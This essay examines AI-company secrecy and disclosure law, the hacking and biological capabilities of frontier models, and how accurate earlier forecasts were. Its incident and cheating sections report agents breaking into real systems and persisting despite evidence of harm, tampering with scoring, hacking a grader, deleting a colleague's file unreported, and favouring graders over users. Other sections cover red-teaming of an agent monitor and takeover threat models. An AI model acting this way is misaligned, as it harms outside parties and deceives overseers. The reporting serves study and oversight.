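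Outside evaluators can check more, but their terms vary a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so.

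That right to disclose matters because readers who know about a redaction know where to be careful. If a company can veto a whole review, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review by METR, but a company could do so without leaving a trace.

Companies seem to remove more from evaluators' public reports when they show the evaluators more. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions. METR also reported that its early 2026 study of four companies had no important redactions beyond those it marked. METR assessed Anthropic's research in much more depth, and Anthropic removed far more from that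 assessment. Evaluators with better access may therefore reach better-informed conclusions but publish less of the reasoning behind them.

Evaluators sometimes find problems that the company has missed. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, describes an exercise from October 2026 in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Testers also found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, but in both cases the company had to invite the testers first.

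### Leaks and the German wiki

Luck mostly determines what the public learns from leaks. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on draft Anthropic documents that the company had accidentally left publicly accessible. They revealed that Claude Mythos existed less than two weeks before Anthropic announced it. The drafts were marketing material, so they showed how the company planned to describe the model but offered little evidence about its safety.

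In early September 2026, evidence also emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Kahn distinguishes this swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. He covers the incident in one sentence, without saying when it happened, how long OpenAI had known about it or what the agents were trying to do.

The damage to the wiki page was presumably small. But a second swarm had acted on someone else's website, which was important evidence about whether the Hugging Face attack was a freak event or part of a pattern. That same weekend, OpenAI published detailed figures on how much work its agents were doing for its researchers but said nothing about the incident.

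Outsiders are more likely to discover incidents on public websites like the wiki, where anyone can look at the pages and their editing history. If agents misbehave entirely inside a company's own network, only the company has the logs, so the public record probably underrepresents such incidents.

### People who leave

For years, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

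Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

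These agreements are a reason to be careful with older evidence. The small number of public warnings from former OpenAI staff before mid-2024 may mean that few were worried, or that those who were had signed one.

People who leave AI companies now speak more freely. Joe Benton, who had managed a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, left in late August 2026. He explained why in a post on 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation. The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes the post, which said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that people might not survive the arrival of machines much smarter than themselves. He thought it unacceptable to develop such technology without more public oversight, and he wanted to work from outside to keep the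 public informed.

Benton's central claim was that a company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, "without the public ever knowing". The word "ever" is probably too strong, because thousands of people work at these companies and a large jump in ability would soon affect their products and spending. A delay of several months is much easier to believe. METR's review came 113 days after the date that the August report described. At twice the earlier pace of research, 113 days would produce about seven months of progress at the old rate, and at ten times the pace, about three years.

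Resignations have another weakness as a source, which is that former staff usually must still keep technical information confidential. They tend to publish their conclusions without the data, so readers of a post like Benton's have to judge the person more than the evidence.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on disclosing some of this hidden information. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is closely modeled on it. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

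| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Internal use of models | Large companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments | Largely follows California | Mostly outside the Act if use is purely internal, though the code expects signatories to assess risks during development |
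| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on these risks and report serious dangers to the authorities or internally; large companies need an anonymous channel | Adds no protection of its own; the state's general employment law applies | EU whistleblower law protects workers, including former ones, who report breaches |

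California law requires Anthropic to consider the risks of using Model 2 internally and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and it requires a public report on a new model only when a company makes the model available to others. So the state may learn about a model that the public has never heard of.

The German wiki incident probably would not have had to be reported either, because a swarm taking over a web page does not easily fit any of California's categories of "critical safety incident". Most of them require death, injury or a large-scale catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

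SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The sentence about the factor of two would be hard to challenge under this rule, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. California also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the reason for the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

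Whistleblower protection has a large gap. SB 53 would not have protected Coxon, because he worked on pretraining and spoke publicly. An engineer without a safety role can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers suspected lawbreaking, and much of what worries insiders is legal. Of the three systems, only the European one partly protects people who go public, usually when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But it covers breaches of EU law, and most people with the relevant knowledge work outside the EU, in California or London.

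### How much secrecy is justified?

The usual argument for secrecy is that it keeps competitors from speeding up too, and people who want a slowdown have reason to take this seriously. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits, and the same redaction can do both.

Theft is a second concern, because everyone who receives a secret becomes a target. In two notable incidents in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A less careful organisation holding the same documents might have had them stolen.

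Some information is dangerous to disclose. If Anthropic had announced that its biological weapons filters were off for some users while they were still off, it would have revealed a gap that people could exploit. That risk justifies delaying disclosure by days or weeks, but not staying silent after the repair.

None of these arguments supports withholding everything. Readers can learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the figure of 1.97, so Anthropic could have published it in August with little harm. The same is true of the date on which staff started using a model, or the number of serious incidents in a quarter.

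A committee of the British House of Commons has been examining the argument about competitors. On 27 November 2026 it wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and the reasons for the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

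The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and that White's answer reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne's argument is stronger than White's, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR under similar conditions. But members of Parliament would need expert help to use the material, because even METR's staff found much of it ambiguous.

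The United States Congress could go further and subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to produce documents or testify. Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, has proposed this. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know and really think about the subject.

Under every voluntary arrangement, the company controls what it shares. A subpoena would get around that control. Congress knows what to ask Anthropic for because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to say that evidence was missing. No such report exists on OpenAI. But if Congress pursued only Anthropic, other companies would have a good reason to refuse outsiders similar access. Demanding the same few kinds of evidence from every leading company would avoid that problem and also show whether Anthropic's acceleration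 is typical.

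## Are AI systems becoming more dangerous as they become more capable?

Even with a complete set of internal documents, Congress could not determine how dangerous a model is, because the harm depends on who can use it, what it tends to do unasked and how good the defences are, as well as on what it can do. Defences include the model's refusals, monitoring and the security of whatever it might attack.

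A change in one of these four factors can outweigh a change in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) that involved hacking, up from 59%. Someone who tries a jailbreak only once is therefore less likely to get help from the more capable model.

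Danger can also rise much faster than capability. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 32 steps and a single failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 72%, although someone testing the steps one by one would hardly notice the improvement.

Misuse and loss of control depend on the four factors in different ways. In misuse, a person directs the model, so the risk depends heavily on who has access and what the model refuses to do. Keeping a model from the public does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company still runs the model and sometimes tests it with the safeguards off.

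### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the clearest record of what these models can do in a complete cyberattack. AISI builds simulated company networks, gives a model a goal and lets the model work without human help.

Taking over one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only moderately behind, with an average of 16 steps, but it never finished.

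By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded twice as many times as the earlier one and had also succeeded against a second network, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The model's name had not changed, so a company can have a model that is noticeably better at hacking without announcing anything new.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
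|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

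The earlier networks were small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test with stronger security and no planted weakness. The test, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

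Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in a row are also hard to attribute to luck, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about 5% of the time.

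Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error gave the models too much access to internal systems, so they started almost where an intruder would be after breaking in. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network also had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this made the test harder in one way and easier in another, because a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to search.

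The most important difference is probably that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. A watchful team would have many chances to notice a model that experiments for 15 hours. The setup error matters less, because real attackers often start with a stolen password or some other foothold. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

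*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, so some targets still seem too difficult for them.

AISI considers hacking skill largely a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can't avoid the danger just by not teaching its models to hack. It can train them to refuse and limit who uses them, as OpenAI has done. In August OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities, and days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of the older Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a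 less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. That level includes models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Restrictions like these don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' ability. Until they do, defenders have some time to use closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

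### Biological weapons

Researchers can simulate a cyberattack from beginning to end, but they can't safely do the same for a biological attack, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what a model knows and whether it refuses to help. In May 2025 Anthropic added special protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

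The most recent figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measure how well these protections hold. The tracker, which the security startup launched in December 2026, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past a model's biological safeguards at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Those numbers are less reassuring if someone keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a person would need 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon, for an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a company may notice the attempts and close the account. Even with one forbidden answer, the person would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon.

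Specialised biological models are a separate problem. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models reduced their dangerous abilities and left their other abilities largely intact. Further training might restore the dangerous abilities, however. Developers can also restrict the most sensitive tools to approved users, but this helps only if outsiders can't rebuild them. AISI has started testing whether AI coding agents can re-create such tools from limited published information.

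These findings are better evidence about safeguards than about how much the underlying danger has grown. The case that AI has become more dangerous is therefore weaker for biology than for hacking, though the possible harm from biology is greater and vaccines take far longer to produce than software updates.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during safety or security tests.

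On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records, described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

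The harm varied from case to case. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

On 4 August, AISI reported an incident of its own, describing sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An accidental internet connection can't explain it, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

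CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems. These are only the cases that companies disclosed or outsiders noticed, as outsiders did with the OpenAI swarm on a German wiki.

Anthropic first described its incidents mainly as operational failures and thought Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

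The change came from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident and edited the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model mention more often that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same computer output without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

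Security specialists have offered a less alarming interpretation. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, sees OpenAI's case as more about containment than about an attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, from Constellation Research, argues that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But nobody had asked the models to attack these particular victims, and isolating models properly was evidently difficult even for some of the world's best-funded companies.

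The incidents were also rare. TechSpot reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a difficult situation, because most runs probably offered no similar opportunity. When Anthropic recreated important parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

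### Do newer models behave better?

In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time. Anthropic interprets this improvement cautiously. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. They might also have become better at recognising tests.

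Gray Swan has compared more companies. Its cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a forbidden boundary or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

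GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Some of the most capable models cheated least, and the gap between companies suggests that training affects cheating more than capability does.

AISI reached a similar conclusion in July, when it studied cheating in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be chance, so these three models show no clear trend. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between cheating and capability, but warns that later models could get better at cheating.

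Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, some warnings increased cheating. Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. When given no special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

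The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. When OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could be right, because a model that misbehaves less in everyday work can still misbehave more in a hacking exercise.

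Total harm might not fall even if AI systems misbehave less often per task. If the rate of serious misbehaviour halves while companies run four times as many agents, the number of incidents doubles. The same reckless act can also do more damage when the AI is better at hacking.

There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical, and about 41% as negligible. The complaints are unverified, but they suggest that agents cause real damage outside laboratories. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

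### Learning to please the grader

Good test results are hard to interpret if training teaches models to aim for high scores. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

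This is good evidence that the training itself can push a model towards pleasing its grader. A good grader rewards what users want, so the difference between pleasing the grader and pleasing users is usually invisible until the grader makes a mistake that the model can exploit.

The study is limited to a single training run of a model that is now old, without the safety training that companies use partly to counter such tendencies. The researchers also had to plant the conflicting beliefs. The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves well only to satisfy graders, though a low cheating rate doesn't rule that out.

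### From misbehaviour to loss of control

Does any of this support the fear that people will lose control of AI? Cheating on small tasks points to larger problems where more is at stake, according to a view that Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports. There is some experimental support for this. In August 2026 Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as InternetUA notes. But more serious misbehaviour is still far from a takeover. To get there, four further things have to be true:

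1. Companies keep producing models that pursue a task or a score in ways people would object to.
2. They fail to find and correct this before the models become much more capable.
3. At least one such model tries to stop people from correcting it.
4. It succeeds, despite other safeguards and the people and AI systems working against it.

Someone who thinks each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would put the risk at about 6%. At 80% each, the risk would be 41%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% requires an average of about 56%. People who look at the same incidents and disagree modestly about each point can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

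There is strong evidence that companies still produce such models. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and Mythos 5 persisted despite good evidence that it was harming real people. Rates have fallen in some tests, but reinforcement learning still encourages models to look for shortcuts.

It is less clear whether companies will correct the problem in time. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. One of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Asking the model doesn't solve this, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. However, Anthropic's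 new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in tests, and the company could study the failure and train later models that did better.

The evidence is weakest on whether models will resist correction. Anthropic found no hidden goals, coordination or attempts to conceal anything in its four cases. The models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given. OpenAI's swarm came closer to the feared behaviour, because the agents worked together and tried to hack the system grading them, but they seem to have done so to get a better test result.

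Researchers who doubt that this kind of recklessness will lead to catastrophe can reasonably argue that it ends with the task. A model whose goal is to solve an exercise has no obvious use for power next year, and one whose goal is a high score has a reason to obey whoever awards it. Christiano, who sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, is among those who worry about this training. The usual reply is that a capable enough model could get a high score more reliably by taking control of the grading than by doing the work, and would then have a reason to stop people from regaining control. No experiment has yet shown a model doing this on a scale that people could not reverse.

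Zero Energy makes a successful takeover more plausible, since a model that can break into a hardened network might be able to steal computing power or copy itself elsewhere. But the test ended with a single break-in. It did not measure whether the model could hide from defenders or keep its access after they responded, and a lasting takeover would require both.

In every incident so far, people stopped the model and repaired at least some of the damage. Optimists expect this to continue, with each failure helping companies make the next model safer. Learning from failures this way works only if early failures are small enough to survive and the next model isn't too much more capable than the last. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, though AISI says it might have with more time. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, solved it in every completed run.

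## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Some insiders who now expect very capable AI within a few years have made earlier forecasts whose dates have passed. Grading a forecast requires the speaker's original words, the date and a test that other people can apply. Many well-known statements have no such test, so nobody can show that they were wrong.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" and added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He did not say whose code he meant.

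If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code, and only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better figures would be very unlikely to close such a wide gap.

A more lenient test of the forecast counts only Anthropic's code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have come close to that if throwaway scripts were counted. Amodei had recently said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether AI really wrote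 90% of all the company's code, he said it did on many teams.

By late January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic therefore probably passed 90% between one and five months after Amodei's six-month limit, and his looser twelve-month forecast came true at the company. Daring Fireball's blogger had saved the forecast, expecting to laugh at it. A year later, in March 2026, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI probably wrote more than 90% of new code everywhere, and that much of it was software nobody would have written before.

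The forecast is less impressive than it sounded, because AI's share of the lines of code may rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Kwa suggests that AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on code worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

In the same talk, Amodei made another forecast, which attracted far less attention. He said Anthropic's models were approaching the company's third safety level, at which a model could help an unskilled person make a chemical or biological weapon, and that "we may actually hit that this year." Two months later, Anthropic applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4. The forecast was correct, but it was an easy one for a chief executive, who knows which models are in training and helps decide when a threshold applies.

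### Musk, Altman and Aschenbrenner

Elon Musk has made much the same forecast several times. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" (*Elon Musk*, Inquirer.net, 2024). A month later he said "around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). By September 2025 he had moved the date to 2026, according to Fortune.

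Musk never explained how to tell whether an AI is smarter than every person. A reasonable test is whether it can do any mental job at least as well as the best human, and no AI came close in 2025. That October, the best AI agent matched a professional on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecast would be correct under an easier test, such as breadth of knowledge, but AI could arguably have passed that test before Musk made the forecast. The 2026 version of the forecast has less than four weeks left, and Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on most freelance projects.

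Sam Altman's forecasts are harder to grade because he hedges more. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. That November, he said "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI, a statement that includes no date.

His 2025 statements are more useful. In January he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programming agents did spread quickly, but there is little sign that they changed the output of ordinary companies in 2025, so this was at best half right. In June he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out new insights, which was clearly right given AI's results in mathematics that year. In September he thought it would become plausible within "another couple of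 years" for AI to make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own.

This also came early. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the result as about 17 million lines of code, which two organisations behind the proof checker Lean endorsed the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can prove that people would never have found a proof without AI, but their failure to find one in 167 years is about as good a test as Altman's wording allows.

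In August 2026 Altman said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. Outsiders may never be able to show that he was wrong, because the system is internal and he decides what counts as AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated how far computing power and better methods had contributed to the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and argued that another leap of that size was likely by 2027. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

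The claim about graduates has come true for well-defined work, though the word "many" made it likely to. The date for the claim about researchers has not arrived yet, and almost no outcome could disprove a claim that something is "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner was more informative about the form progress would take. He expected chatbots to become agents that work like remote colleagues, and this has largely happened in programming.

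### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In a forecast sent to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic described "powerful AI" in unusual detail. It listed four properties and wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

On its web page about the submission, Anthropic made a bolder forecast, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It cited an essay in which Amodei had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In his talk that month, Amodei spoke of two, three or maybe four more years, with "70 or 80 percent" confidence. Within a single month, the company and its chief executive gave dates ranging from late 2026 to early 2029. In the submission, Anthropic also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January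 2029.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes the start of July 2027 as a fair deadline for the bolder version of Anthropic's forecast. If AI obviously can't do what Anthropic described by then, the forecast was wrong. The deadline hasn't passed, but the forecast's criteria can already be compared with the AI of December 2026.

| Anthropic's criterion | Position in December 2026 |
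|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Met in mathematics and parts of computer science, not shown in most fields |
| Navigates all interfaces available to a human doing digital work | Mostly met |
| Reasons through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks | Met for hours, partly for days, not for weeks |
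| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Cannot be judged |

**Nobel-level ability.** The Riemann proof and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication would have made any mathematician or theoretical computer scientist famous. Biology and engineering have no comparable public list of results. Nobel winners are also good at finding new approaches, and the two models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method did poorly. It is therefore far from established that AI has reached this level in "most disciplines", though it could have done so in some fields where no one has tested it.

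**Interfaces.** AI agents now read screens, type, click and browse the web, and Anthropic's forecast requires little more than that. It's unclear whether they can use "all" interfaces, because nobody has tested every kind of software that office workers use. Amodei's essay set a much higher standard, that AI would do all these things better than the most capable humans, and the freelance results show that it doesn't.

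**Long tasks.** Redwood Research notes that "hours, days, or even weeks" could mean how long the AI works or how long a person would need. GPT-6 Astra meets the first, easier standard for days, since its median break-in on AISI's hardest test network took 42.6 hours without human help. On the second, METR's 27-hour horizon equals about three and a half working days, but only at a 50% success rate and on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic compared its powerful AI to "a highly capable employee", which would not describe someone who failed half of such tasks. Tasks that take a person several weeks are still well beyond the horizon.

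Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 run chemistry experiments on laboratory robots in 2023. If sending commands to machines is enough to meet Anthropic's criterion about the physical world, AI met it before Anthropic made its forecast. If Anthropic meant that AI could run a laboratory or factory reliably, no public measurement shows whether AI has met the criterion.

Redwood Research also inferred a stricter test from Amodei's essay. Under this test, powerful AI must be able to automate AI research fully or almost fully, as well as most white-collar work that people can do remotely. AI has not publicly met either requirement, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests AI had not met the first one inside the company by October.

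Anthropic published no intermediate forecasts that would show whether its forecast of powerful AI was on track. So in late 2025 Redwood Research wrote a timeline that would lead to powerful AI in March 2027 and compared it with its own expectations. Redwood gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

| Measure inside an AI company | Timeline leading to powerful AI in March 2027 | Redwood Research's expectation for the end of 2026 | What happened |
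|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Many months of human work by September 2026 | Nearly a day | About 14 hours, if Redwood's rule of halving METR's horizon still works |
| Effective speed-up of research engineers | 5 times by September 2026 | 1.75 times | Uncertain |
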